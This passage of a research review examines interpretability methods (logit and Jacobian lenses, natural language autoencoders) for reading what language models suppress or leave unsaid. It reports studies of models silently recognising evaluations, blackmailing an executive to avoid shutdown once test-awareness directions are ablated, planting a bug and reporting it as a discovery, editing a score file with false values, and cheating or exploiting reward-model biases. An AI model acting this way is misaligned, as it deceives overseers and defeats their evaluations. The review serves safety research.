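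In the output, the average probability of "yes" was 0.2% without an injection and only 0.3% with one. But the logit lens showed a "yes" signal emerging at about layer 48, well after the injection site. The gap between runs with and without an injection was widest at layers 58 to 62, where the probability of "yes" under injection approached 100%. That probability then dropped sharply in the last two or three layers. The lens's standing bias towards some tokens can't explain the gap, since it would affect both kinds of run.

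The researchers next added a document to the prompt. It explained how information from earlier tokens reaches later ones and included the abstract of Lindsey's paper. The probability of "yes" after an injection rose to 39.9%, while the false positive rate rose only to 0.8%.

An injection might simply make the model answer "yes" more often. On factual questions with an obvious answer, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment, injections shifted the probability of "yes" by less than 0.2 points. Shifts reached 8 points on matters of taste or definition, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, and 25.8 points on questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids. The question about injected thoughts shifted more, by 39 points, but under several other prompts it shifted less than the questions people often get wrong. The effect may partly come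 from injections shifting answers that were already uncertain.

The researchers also tested whether the activations identified the injected concept. They showed the model a shuffled, numbered list of the nine concepts and used the lens at layer 62 to read which number ranked highest. They measured the result in bits of mutual information, where 0 means the reading was unrelated to the injected concept and 3.17 means it identified all nine perfectly. The score was 0.61 bits without the document and 1.05 with it. The best of 24 combinations of wording and document gave 1.66. Accuracy varied a lot by concept. With the document, the reading was right 99.7% of the time for "programming" and 96% for "truth", but almost never for "cats" or "bread". "Programming" made up 43% of all predictions, so it was also a common wrong answer.

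The document had the opposite effect on Llama 3.3 70B. It lowered accuracy, averaged over runs with and without an injection, from 75% to 38%, mainly because the false positive rate rose to 97%. In Qwen2.5-72B, accuracy with the document was 89%, but other documents worked about as well. Even in the first model, the explanation wasn't essential. When the question was only whether some concept seemed "particularly salient", meaningless filler text gave the highest accuracy of any document, 84%.

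Pearson-Vogel and colleagues suggest three reasons for the late drop in "yes", but tested none of them. Post-training may have taught the model to deny having unusual abilities. The pretraining data may contain few examples of AI systems reporting on their own states. Or the question may be so unfamiliar that the model defaults to "no".

### What the "yes" may be about

In some models, the apparent detection is a general push towards "yes". *Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) found this in Llama 3.1 8B. The strongest injection raised the score of "yes" relative to "no" by 3.19 on the question about injected thoughts, and by 3.22 on questions whose answer was plainly no. However, the same model answered correctly up to 88% of the time when asked which of ten sentences a concept had been injected into, a task where a push towards "yes" doesn't help.

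Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, checked the middle layers for the same problem in two much larger models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. In trials where a model denied detecting anything, the ratio of "yes" to "no" in the middle layers was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than without an injection, and it fell again in the late layers. On ordinary questions with the answer "no", injections lowered this ratio, so the "yes" in the middle layers does seem to depend on the question.

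Still, a model may detect that something is unusual without identifying what it is. When Qwen3-235B detected an injection but named the wrong concept, its answer was "apple" 75% of the time. Lederman and Mahowald also argue that recovering a concept from the activations, as Pearson-Vogel and colleagues did, shows only that the injected vector left a lasting trace, not that the model recognised the trace as an injected thought. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this limit.

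In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added trials in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept but left its activations alone. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B, which had both seemed to detect injections, often reported an injection on these trials too. When offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a third answer, neither model could reliably tell the two kinds of interference apart. Singh and colleagues conclude that the reports may reflect general sensitivity to anything irregular. This fits well with Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' own finding that Qwen-32B did at least as well when it was falsely told in the prompt that its weights had been fine-tuned.

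These are strong objections to the claim that models inspect their own thoughts, but they matter less for predicting behaviour. If a model's middle layers represent that something is wrong and the model answers that nothing is, that answer is a poor guide to what the model would report under another prompt, whether or not we call the ability introspection.

A separate attempt to reproduce Lindsey's result on Llama 405B found no successes in 400 trials, whereas Lederman and Mahowald found detection rates of 4% to 32% in the same model, depending on the layer. Differences in method reduce the conflict between these results. The failed attempt counted a success only if the model noticed the injection, named the concept correctly, did both immediately and stayed coherent. It used two concepts, a compressed copy of the model, and injections at layers 70 to 100 of 126. Lederman and Mahowald got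 their best results at layer 30. At layer 80, the model named the right concept in only 0.7% of coherent replies. At that rate, 400 trials would yield about three successes on average, with a 6% chance of none.

### Counting letters

Late layers can also override a correct letter count. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, asked small open models to complete sentences such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is". The right answer was 1, 2 or 3 equally often, and most models scored close to the 33% expected from guessing. Yet at most layers, linear probes could read the correct count from the activations at the end of the word with over 80% accuracy. The probes were somewhat less accurate at the end of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction, so some of the information doesn't seem to reach that position.

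The logit lens showed that the gap between the probabilities of the model's answer and the correct one widened in the last layers. Qwen2.5-3B almost always answered "1", and its final layer raised the probability of that answer by roughly 30%. In LLaMA 3.2 3B, which spread its answers almost evenly, the increase was about 7%. Models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and models trained to follow instructions showed much the same pattern.

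Datta and colleagues describe these late components as "negative circuits" that suppress the correct answer. The lens curves are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because they cover only prompts that the model got wrong. On those prompts, any late push towards the model's usual answer, "1", must look like suppression of the correct answer. But "1" is correct for a third of the words, and there the same push would look like support for the correct answer. A simpler explanation is that Qwen's last layers favour "1" regardless of the word, and the count is too weak to override that preference. The probes can't show whether the model uses the count at all. A better test would be to remove the late components and see whether the model counts correctly, including for words it already got right.

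### When the later layers are right

Hu and Franke found the reverse pattern in *Deep and shallow thinking in a single forward pass*. They used cognitive reflection problems, which have a tempting wrong answer. In the standard example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents. When read with the logit lens, the early layers favoured the intuitive answer even when the model ended up with the correct one.

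Hu and Franke call their evidence suggestive, but even the possibility that later layers correct an early mistake is reason not to always trust earlier layers over the output. Doing so would give better answers when GPT-J is shown misleading examples, but worse ones in Hu and Franke's cases. It could also fail on a dangerous request, where an early reading might be a first association that later layers rightly reject.

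### Telling suppression from correction

To tell these explanations apart, a researcher can remove the late step and compare what happens to the model's wrong answers with what happens to its right ones:

| What the late step does | Wrong answers after removal | Right answers after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Suppresses a true answer | Many become right | Few change |
| Corrects an error | Few become right | Many become wrong |
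| Calibrates a guess | Some become right | Some become wrong, and the model separates the cases no better than before |

GPT-J fits the first row fairly well, since removing the late layers gained 10 points with wrong examples and cost 1.5 with correct ones.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed interventions for injected concepts, using Gemma 3 27B. Components in the later MLP layers, called gates, promote "no" and are most active when there is no injection. An injection activates many earlier components, which reduce the gates' activity. Resetting the gates to their values from runs without an injection lowered detection from 39.5% to 10.1%.

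Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, found something similar without a yes-or-no question. Their models had to name which of ten positions held an injected concept, or answer "none". Resetting a small group of attention heads made the models answer "none" more often, even when other heads still supplied the location. In Qwen3-4B, the reset heads are in layers 17 to 23 of 36. The components responsible for a change in the output may therefore come much earlier than the layer where a lens shows it.

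The default "no" partly corrects an earlier problem. Before its later training, Gemma claimed to detect an injection in about 40% of trials with one and 42% of trials without, so its "yes" was not evidence of an injection. But the trained model seems to deny injections too often. Macar and colleagues removed the direction in its activations that produces refusals, which Gemma may also use when it denies having thoughts. At a moderate injection strength, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8% and false positives rose from 0% to 7.3%.

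The ablation may simply have made the model more willing to say "yes", although the result looks like the release of a suppressed truth. Psychologists use signal detection theory to separate how well someone detects a signal from how willing they are to report it. Suppose that the evidence inside the model follows a bell curve in trials without an injection and a higher curve of equal width in trials with one, and that the model says "yes" when the evidence passes a threshold. The detection rate of 63.8% and false positive rate of 7.3% after the ablation imply that the curves are 1.8 standard deviations apart. If the curves were the same before the ablation and only the threshold was higher, a detection rate of 10.8% would go with a false positive rate of about 0.1%, which is almost exactly what Macar and colleagues observed. The ablation may therefore have lowered the threshold for reporting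 without improving the evidence, which puts Gemma closer to the third row of the table than the first.

The same calculation gives a different result for Qwen-32B, if we treat its average probabilities as rates. Without the document, the output barely distinguished trials with injections from trials without them. Lowering the threshold until false positives reached 0.8% would have raised detection to only 1% or 2%, not the 39.9% observed with the document. The document must therefore have done more than make "yes" more likely on all trials. The middle layers already distinguished the trials without the document, so the most likely explanation is that it let more of this information reach the output. This is better evidence of suppression, although the document could have changed the computation at any layer. A more direct test would leave the prompt unchanged, remove what the last two or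 three layers add, and check whether "yes" appears after injections but not without them.

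## Does harmful content behind a refusal show a disposition to cause harm?

Late layers sometimes suppress an answer that was present in earlier layers, which matters for safety if the answer was dangerous. Suppose a model refuses to explain how to make a poisonous gas, but its middle layers contain words that belong in an explanation. Those words may be evidence that the model is disposed to help, or they may only reflect how it represents what it is refusing to explain.

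### Harmful text decoded from earlier layers

Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Who's asking?*, found early evidence of hidden harmful content in two chat models, Llama 2 13B and Vicuna 13B. They started with a standard set of 500 harmful requests and kept those each model refused (169 for Llama 2 and 157 for Vicuna). They decoded replies from layers 1 to 5 instead of the last layer, and three people rated each reply as harmful, safe or not informative. More of these replies were harmful than in the models' ordinary output, especially for Vicuna.

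The raters agreed only modestly, at 0.324 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Early decoding also made the text less fluent, so more of the replies were uninformative. Lenses usually show little but noise in layers as early as the first five of 40.

In a second experiment, the researchers used 100 requests reworded to seem less obviously harmful. Llama 2 normally answered 39% of these. Decoding from the best single layer raised this only to 40%, but at least one layer after the 13th produced an answer to 55% of the requests. Ghandeharioun and colleagues infer that different layers hold safeguards against different requests. But a dozen altered versions of a model might together answer more requests than one intact version just because they have more attempts. The replies show what the model can produce when someone interferes with its computation, which is weak evidence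 of what it would do otherwise.

### Recognising a danger and being inclined to cause it

A more basic objection is that a model has to represent a danger to refuse a request because of it. Without a concept of poison, it couldn't distinguish the question about gas from a question about cleaning a bath. Being able to read a hazard from the middle layers may therefore show only that the model understands the hazard, as a safe model also must.

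Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that models represent harmfulness and refusal as different directions in their activations. At the last token of the user's request, activations clustered by whether the request was harmful, even when the model went on to comply. At the last token of the whole prompt, they clustered by whether the model would refuse. The researchers then followed each harmless request with a question about whether it could cause harm. Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the model's answer from "No" to "Certainly". Steering along the refusal direction could make the model refuse harmless requests, but it usually left the answer to this question at "No".

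The harmfulness signal hardly changed when Zhao and colleagues retrained models to accept harmful requests. Because the signal is about as strong in a model that complies as in one that refuses, its likelihood ratio is close to 1, so it barely helps distinguish the two.

Other studies have found that models can detect harm and still comply. In *SafeDepth* (2026), a study of models that vary how much computation each token receives, a probe at layer 20 already identified danger in 62 of 200 harmful prompts that still ended in a harmful answer. *SEAM* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer. When asked whether they should stop, agents that reasoned first answered yes on 90% to 97% of harmful tasks and 9% to 15% of harmless versions. Yet asking them just before the harmful step made them only 11.5 percentage points less likely to take it.

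One explanation is that models learn to recognise harm and to refuse at different stages of training. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) followed the open model OLMo-3 through its training. The model's representation of moral content formed during pretraining and changed little in later training. The direction for refusal was mostly new, with a cosine similarity of only 0.155 to its nearest equivalent before safety training (1 would mean the same direction, 0 an unrelated one). Removing the refusal direction barely changed the model's moral judgments. In a Llama model, however, refusals seemed to draw on moral content more broadly.

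The objection doesn't rule out every harmful reading, because recognising a danger usually takes less knowledge than causing it. A model can identify a request for a poison as dangerous without working out a recipe. Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025), in *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, also found that probes could often recover values that a model declined to state, and that these values tracked the model's comparative judgments about the same subjects. This suggests that the model uses the information in other tasks, though it doesn't show that the model is willing to cause harm with it.

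Detecting the content of a harmful act is also not the same as detecting an intention to carry it out. *Position* (2026), a critique of research that attributes human-like motives to models, tested existing deception probes on sarcasm and on deceptive lines that a model had been told to recite or translate. The probes often gave false alarms because the text contained falsehoods without any intent to deceive.

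### Two training histories with the same refusals

A stronger study would test models that refuse equally well for the means of causing harm, separately from recognition of it. Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) tried to do this in *DANGERLENS*, using Alibaba's open Qwen1.5 models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters.

For each size, they made two kinds of model. The *control* models went straight into safety training on 1,000 harmful requests paired with safe replies. The *exposed* models first trained on the same requests paired with harmful replies, then received the same safety training. They repeated this three times for each size. After safety training, average compliance with 320 requests from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful behaviour, was below 0.5% in every group.

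Yang and colleagues then

1. fitted a Jacobian lens, which uses the average effect of a layer's vector on later output, to each model using ordinary text;
2. gave the models 800 harmful requests, 100 from each of eight categories such as self-harm and cyber abuse;
3. applied the lens at each layer and at four points in the reply (the first token and the points 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through), keeping the top 20 tokens each time;
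4. had another language model, Qwen2.5-32B, judge whether each token named something concrete and relevant to the request;
5. had the same judge assign each relevant token a role in a separate pass.

The possible roles were a harmful goal, a means of causing harm, recognition of the danger, a safety measure, benign analysis, and irrelevant or unclear. The main measure counted only concrete tokens that named harmful goals or means. The judge saw the request, its category and the token, but not the model's reply or which model or layer the token came from.

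Two human annotators checked a sample of 700 request–token pairs for relevance. On the 100 pairs that both rated, they agreed 94% of the time under a rule that tolerated some differences. They also confirmed 107 of 110 explicit hazard terms that the judge had marked as concrete and relevant. But the annotators didn't check the roles, which the study relies on to answer the objection about mere recognition.

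The roles are also hard to assign from a single word. Like "bleach", "phishing" could belong to instructions or to a warning, and the judge has no information about how the network uses the word. *Silent Alarm* (2026) proposes a Jacobian-lens readout as a measure of how well models *recognise* danger, so similar words could count in a model's favour on that measure.

### What the lens found

Comparing control and exposed models helps with this problem because the same judge labelled tokens for both. On average, the exposed models had more tokens for harmful goals and means than the controls at all three sizes. Between 45% and 90% of the way through the network, a range the researchers had fixed after a pilot run, the gap was 0.07 tokens per 20-token list in the smallest model, 0.11 in the 4B model and 0.07 in the 7B model. For the 4B model, that is about one extra token in every nine lists.

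The gap was close to zero at the first layer and grew in deeper layers. It peaked at 0.26 near the midpoint of the 4B model, and closer to the output in the other two models. It was positive in 21 of the 24 combinations of model size and hazard category. The exceptions were violence at 0.5B, and cyber abuse and identity-targeted abuse at 7B.

The choice of lens changed the results considerably. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, which used one run per model size, the logit lens showed no clear gap at 0.5B and smaller gaps than the Jacobian lens at 4B and 7B. When they fitted one Jacobian lens to the original model and applied it to both the control and the exposed model, the gaps were 0.14, 0.30 and 0.24. The difference therefore kept the same direction across versions of the Jacobian lens, but its size varied.

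The gap could arise in at least two ways without any greater access to harmful means. First, the exposed models might recognise danger more strongly, and the judge might classify some of the resulting words as means. Yang and colleagues describe the counts for recognition as a control but don't report the figures, so readers can't check this. Second, the two models may word their refusals differently, and three of the four readings come from partway through those refusals. A model that names the danger in its refusal would probably show more dangerous words internally. Feeding both models the same refusal and repeating the readings would test the second explanation.

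### What happened after retraining

Yang and colleagues next trained both kinds of model on the same harmful examples and measured how often the models complied with the HarmBench requests. The table shows the results alongside the gaps found with the lens.

| Model size | Lens gap (tokens per list) | Compliance after 200 examples, control / exposed | Compliance after 1,000 examples, control / exposed |
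|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 0.07 | 18.5% / 25.4% | 26.7% / 29.6% |
| 4B | 0.11 | 32.9% / 44.8% | 40.7% / 41.0% |
| 7B | 0.07 | 43.3% / 47.3% | 45.8% / 51.5% |

The exposed models were initially more susceptible at every size. The difference was clearest in the 4B model, where it was about 12 points after 200 examples but had disappeared by 800. The 7B result is much less certain because the gap after 200 examples was only 4 points, while the standard deviation between runs was 7 to 8 points within each group. With only three runs, the 95% interval around the control models' 43.3% extends about 18 points in either direction, although comparing matched runs could give a more precise estimate of the gap.

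The control models were also very susceptible. At 7B, fine-tuning on 200 harmful examples raised their compliance from 0.1% to 43.3%, so earlier exposure accounted for only a small part of the exposed models' susceptibility. This agrees with the general finding, reviewed in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026), that a small amount of harmful fine-tuning can substantially weaken safety training.

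Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, offer a mathematical account of how equal behaviour can hide unequal susceptibility. At any point in a reply, let *P* be the probability that the finished reply will be safe. Let *s* be the model's distribution over next tokens given that the reply will end up safe, and *u* its distribution given that it will end up unsafe. If a training step changes the logits by a small amount Δ*z*, the probability of a safe reply changes by approximately

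*P*(1 − *P*) · (*s* − *u*) · Δ*z*

Two models that comply equally often have the same *P*, but they can differ in *u*, which describes what they write in the rare cases where they comply. For example, two models might each comply once in 500 attempts, with one writing something close to the harmful training examples and the other writing something quite different. Retraining on those examples raises the scores of tokens that the first model already favours in its unsafe replies, so the same small step reduces its safety more than the second model's.

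Huang and colleagues use this account mainly to explain why earlier safety training makes a model faster to realign after its safety degrades. Yang and colleagues studied the reverse sequence, harmful training followed by safety training. The extra words their lens found might be a trace of *u*, but the researchers didn't test that explanation.

### Does the lens predict susceptibility?

The lens readings differed between the two training histories, and so did the models' responses to retraining. This doesn't show that the lens predicts how easily a model can be retrained, because earlier harmful training could have caused both differences independently. In that case, a model with an unusually large lens gap wouldn't necessarily be unusually easy to retrain.

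Yang and colleagues designed a suitable test of whether a larger lens gap predicts a larger susceptibility gap for the same hazard and training run. They reserved 400 prompts, measured compliance after 200 and 400 harmful examples, and specified a regression on 72 observations from nine runs that allowed for average differences between model sizes and between hazards. The paper describes this analysis but does not report the result, so we still do not know how well the lens predicts susceptibility for a particular hazard or model.

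The averages in the table don't show whether a larger lens gap goes with a larger susceptibility gap. The 4B model has the largest lens gap of the three models, but its susceptibility gap is the largest after 200 examples and the smallest after 1,000. With only three sizes, either pattern could easily be a coincidence.

The paper's case studies are no better as evidence that the lens can predict a model's replies after retraining. In one, the lens showed "phishing" behind a 4B model's refusal, and the word appeared in a harmful reply to the same prompt after the model was retrained on 200 harmful examples. But the researchers chose which cases to publish after checking that the word appeared in the later reply. "Phishing" occurred in 5 of the 72 lists for that prompt, and "credentials", from another case, occurred in only 1 of 72. In a fair test, the researchers would choose the words before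 retraining and count how often they failed to appear in the later replies.

Yang and colleagues suggest their method for cases where earlier training data are unavailable, but their measure compares an exposed model with a matched control. Someone auditing a model with an unknown history would normally have no such control. Without one, they would need to know how many harmful tokens are normal for a model of that kind, and how much this number varies among models that have never trained on harmful examples.

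### Acting now and changing later

A model can have almost no disposition to comply with harmful requests as it stands but a strong disposition to start complying after a little more training, just as an unmagnetised iron nail doesn't attract pins but readily becomes magnetic when someone strokes it with a magnet. The models in the DangerLens study were like this. Before retraining, the control and exposed models had almost the same disposition to act, at least on the 320 requests tested, with the most probable token chosen at every step. Other wordings or random sampling might have revealed a difference, but the study didn't test them.

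*Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) formally defines a related disposition, which it calls *elasticity*. A model is elastic if training on a dataset much smaller than its alignment dataset can bring it close to its behaviour before alignment. As with other dispositions, whether a model is elastic depends on the conditions, including the data and the training method. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, for example, proposes a form of fine-tuning that reinforces refusals as the model learns from new data. The same model could revert easily under ordinary fine-tuning and less easily under this method.

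The DangerLens results therefore support a limited claim about susceptibility in small models from 2024 with brief, simple safety training. They don't show that a model with hazardous words behind its refusal is currently inclined to cause harm. Susceptibility matters most to a developer deciding whether to release a model's weights or let customers fine-tune it, because other people could then supply the harmful examples. If the model is fixed and the public can only prompt it, the developer mainly needs to know how it would respond to untried prompts, which the study didn't measure.

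## Can activations reveal suspicions and aims that a model leaves unsaid?

Developers usually run tests to find out how a model will respond to prompts they haven't tried. If the model shows evaluation awareness, its good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of how it would behave elsewhere.

Suppose a model behaves well in all 180 runs of a test. If the runs are independent and resemble ordinary use, we can be 95% confident that its true rate of misbehaviour is below 1.7%. If the model wrote in 128 of the runs that it recognised the test, discarding those leaves 52 and raises the limit to 5.6%. If it also recognised the test in half of those 52 without mentioning it, only 26 runs show how it acts when it suspects nothing, and the limit is 11%. But a researcher can't tell from the text which of the 52 runs to discard.

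Developers mostly measure evaluation awareness by having another model search the written reasoning for remarks about being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from the UK AI Security Institute that show the weakness of this method. When the institute asked after an interaction, Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5. Without being asked, it mentioned being tested in only 2.3% of cases, down from 11.0% for Opus 4.5.

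### Turning an activation into sentences

Because a lens returns separate words, "test" could refer to the model's own situation or to the software it is debugging. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced a method that produces whole sentences. It uses three copies of a language model. The target stays frozen and supplies the activations, a *verbalizer* turns an activation into text, and a *reconstructor* turns the text back into an activation. The researchers, who work at Anthropic,

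1. took activations from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the target, at the last token of many truncated texts;
2. had Claude Opus 4.5 summarise what a model would be "thinking about" at each of those points;
3. trained the verbalizer to write the summary given the activation, and the reconstructor to produce the activation given the summary;
4. stopped using summaries, had the verbalizer describe new activations in its own words, and rewarded it when the reconstructor rebuilt an activation accurately;
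5. trained the reconstructor at the same time to rebuild activations from these descriptions.

The activation takes the place of one token in a fixed prompt, so the verbalizer never sees the conversation itself. A penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour helps keep its text readable. The researchers scored the result by the fraction of variance explained:

1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt activations) / (average squared distance of activations from their mean)

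A score of 0 means doing no better than guessing the average activation every time, and 1 is perfect. The score was about 0.3 to 0.4 after step 3 and 0.6 to 0.8 at the end.

Because the reconstructor turns text into activations, researchers can also edit a description and test the effect on the target. For the couplet about the carrot, the descriptions of Opus 4.6's activations mentioned "rabbit" as a planned rhyme. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed this to "mouse", reconstructed an activation from each version and added the difference to the model's own activation. This changed the rhyme about half the time. In another experiment, Opus 4.6 gave even numbers when the user asked for odd ones, because the system prompt rewarded even numbers. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd answers much more likely. This is better evidence than the rhyme because the edit contained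 no word that the model could simply repeat. However, the behaviour was fragile and did not seem to occur through Anthropic's public interface.

### How often Claude seemed to recognise a test

To measure evaluation awareness in Opus 4.6, the researchers picked 50 random tokens from each response, generated a description at each one, and had another model judge whether it referred to a test. One such description was enough to flag the whole transcript. The judge agreed with the researchers on 97% of 186 descriptions that they graded by hand. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives these rates:

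| Transcripts | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software problems | 26% |
| A test of destructive actions while coding, such as deleting important files | 16% |
| Real conversations on claude.ai | under 1% |

Claude never mentioned a test in the destructive-action runs. The method's flag rate was above 5% in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those 10 Claude never mentioned a test. The method also flagged 2 of 50 internal coding sessions, both about designing evaluations.

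The rates depend heavily on the rule that one description is enough to flag a transcript. If the 50 descriptions were independent, flagging 0.6% of them would flag 26% of transcripts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the rule arbitrary and use the rates only for comparisons. The method can also miss awareness of being tested. On a blackmail test, Claude remarked in writing on being tested in more transcripts than the method flagged, and even tokens next to such a remark had descriptions that didn't mention a test.

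The judge accepted "Consistent with swebench task format" as awareness. That phrase shows that the model recognised a well-known benchmark, but not that it would have written different code for a real customer.

The researchers checked the measure by changing how likely the model was to suspect a test. Steering towards evaluation awareness raised the rate on all six evaluations they tried, and steering away lowered it. Rewriting prompts to look more like real requests gave an equal or lower rate on all 11 evaluations, although several differences were within the noise. Neither check is conclusive, because the steering vector was added to every layer, including the one the verbalizer reads, so some descriptions may have reflected only the added vector. The rewritten prompts also looked less like benchmark questions, so mentions of benchmarks could have fallen even if those mentions reflected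 only the format.

The Jacobian lens provides a more independent check. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues scored activations by how strongly the lens favoured "fictional" and "simulation" over a hundred unrelated words. The autoencoder method had flagged 198 of about 94,000 positions in audit transcripts of Opus 4.6, and the lens score ranked a flagged position above an unflagged one 85% of the time. The lens score also fell on all 11 sets of rewritten prompts, and the drop was significant on eight of them.

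In a contribution to Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues' *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Neel Nanda points out that both methods rely on the structure of the model's embedding space, so their agreement is only partial corroboration. If the lens picked up awareness that the model didn't mention, Nanda would raise the probability of silent awareness by "a moderate amount". A moderate increase seems about right for the autoencoder too.

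### Invented detail

The descriptions often contain plain errors. One description for the carrot couplet mentioned a person in a white jacket who appears nowhere in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that false claims were usually still related to the topic, and that claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more often true. They therefore read the descriptions for themes and put little weight on single details.

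*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested the four autoencoders that Anthropic released for open models. Between 76% and 93% of the claims in the autoencoders' descriptions contradicted the source text or had no support in it. Yet a judge model given only the descriptions picked the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. When Lek and colleagues trained autoencoders themselves, unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved, whereas the original study found a roughly constant rate.

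A correct statement about something the model has inferred would also count as unsupported if the text doesn't imply it, so these percentages are not quite error rates. But this doesn't help a researcher judge a statement like "the model suspects a test", because the researcher can't check it against the text.

Training on reconstruction does little to remove single false claims from descriptions of activations. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that falsifying one claim in a description increased the error in matching the activation by 0.06 degrees, as measured by a surrogate scorer, while substituting a description of a different activation increased it by 23.86 degrees. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes the underlying point that a sentence can identify a state without describing what the state does. For example,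 "suspects a test" could be a useful label for the activations that staged scenarios produce, even if no later computation in the network depends on a suspicion.

The verbalizer and reconstructor could also develop a private code. In a synthetic setting with known answers, *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) found that jointly trained pairs came to depend on false wording. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for such codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling them and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, which makes a code based on exact wording unlikely, but a code that consistently used "Korea" to mean "Japan" would survive translation.

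Researchers can more safely use the descriptions to form hypotheses, which they then test by other means. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. In one case, the descriptions mentioned Russian well before the user's message reached the word "vodka", the first plausible cue for Russian. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", and they later found faulty training examples that paired translated prompts with untranslated replies. The Jacobian lens showed no Russian words at those early positions, so an auditor who used only the lens would have missed the clue.

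### Removing "fake" and "fictional"

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether suspicion affects behaviour, using a version of the blackmail test with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model acts as an assistant with access to company email and learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down that day. Before the model had written anything, the Jacobian lens showed "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt, "leverage" and "scandal" while the model read about the affair, and "threat" and "survival" when it read about the shutdown.

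The researchers collected 28 tokens of the second kind, including "scenario", "simulation" and "mock", and ablated their directions at every position in the layers where the lens is readable. They then ran six versions of the prompt 30 times each. The share of runs in which Claude wrote that the situation was a test fell from 71% to 3%. Blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 of 180 runs, or 7%.

Nanda objects that the ablation may only have stopped the model from writing certain words. A model that can't write "this is a test" in its reasoning is less likely to act as if it were in one. Nanda still expects some effect beyond this, because the roughly 52 unaltered runs without such remarks contained no blackmail either. If leaving out the remarks were enough to raise the blackmail rate to 7%, the chance of seeing no blackmail in 52 runs would be about 2%. So Claude may have recognised the test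 silently in many of those runs, or the ablation may have done more than suppress the remarks.

Removing the directions for these 28 tokens may have produced the effect by damaging the model. The tokens include "testing", "experiment" and the fragment "fals", and the model presumably needs their directions for ordinary purposes too. Removing 28 unrelated directions would show how much of the effect comes from general interference.

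Even if ablation doesn't damage the model, it leaves it in an unusual state. Outside a test, an intact model can consider whether a situation is fake and conclude that it is real. The ablated model has trouble representing that anything is fake, which might also make it worse at noticing a forged email. The 7% blackmail rate in ablated runs is therefore not an estimate of how often Claude would blackmail a real executive. The experiment does show that Claude's perfect record in the test depended partly on these directions. Much of its restraint remained without them, as the model still declined in 93% of ablated runs, usually on the grounds that blackmail is wrong. Making the scenario more realistic would be a useful complement, because it can reduce suspicion without altering the network.

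### Who chooses the words?

Several of the paper's other audit findings come from single transcripts. In one, Opus 4.6 failed to find a software bug, then decided to plant one and report it as a discovery. The lens showed "panic" as the model changed course and "fake" at the word "add". In another, the model edited a score file instead of improving the system, and the lens showed "manipulation" while the model wrote the false values.

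These readings fit the behaviour well, but a reader has many to choose from. A lens that lists 25 words at each of 50 layers and 1,000 token positions produces 1.25 million entries, and a few would probably look sinister in any transcript. A convincing test has to fix the words and positions before anyone reads the lens output, then count those words at those positions in both the model and a comparison model.

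Gurnee and colleagues came closer to this with two models that other researchers had trained to misbehave. One had learned to cheat on programming tasks through training on documents that described such tricks, followed by reinforcement learning. Gurnee and colleagues gave it 40 ordinary coding prompts, started the response with "I", and counted words such as "fake", "trick" and "secretly" in the top ten at each layer. These words were common in the cheating model and almost absent from a baseline model. Later safety training made them less common but didn't eliminate them. They were absent from every version on prompts that didn't involve coding, which matches the models' behaviour.

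However, the words were already common after the model trained on the documents, before reinforcement learning taught it to cheat. Such a reading may therefore reflect what a model has read about as well as what it is disposed to do.

The other model secretly tried to get higher scores from reward models, the systems that grade answers during training, by exploiting their supposed biases. For instance, it added chocolate to recipes. "Reward" and "bias" appeared in the top 25 on all three kinds of prompt, even on questions like "What is 17 times 23?", and never appeared in the baseline. Neither word appeared with the logit lens. Nanda was impressed, but warned that a model trained to have one odd aim may represent that topic everywhere, while a model whose aim arose naturally might not. The researchers also knew which words to count, whereas someone who didn't know the aim would have had to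 notice them.

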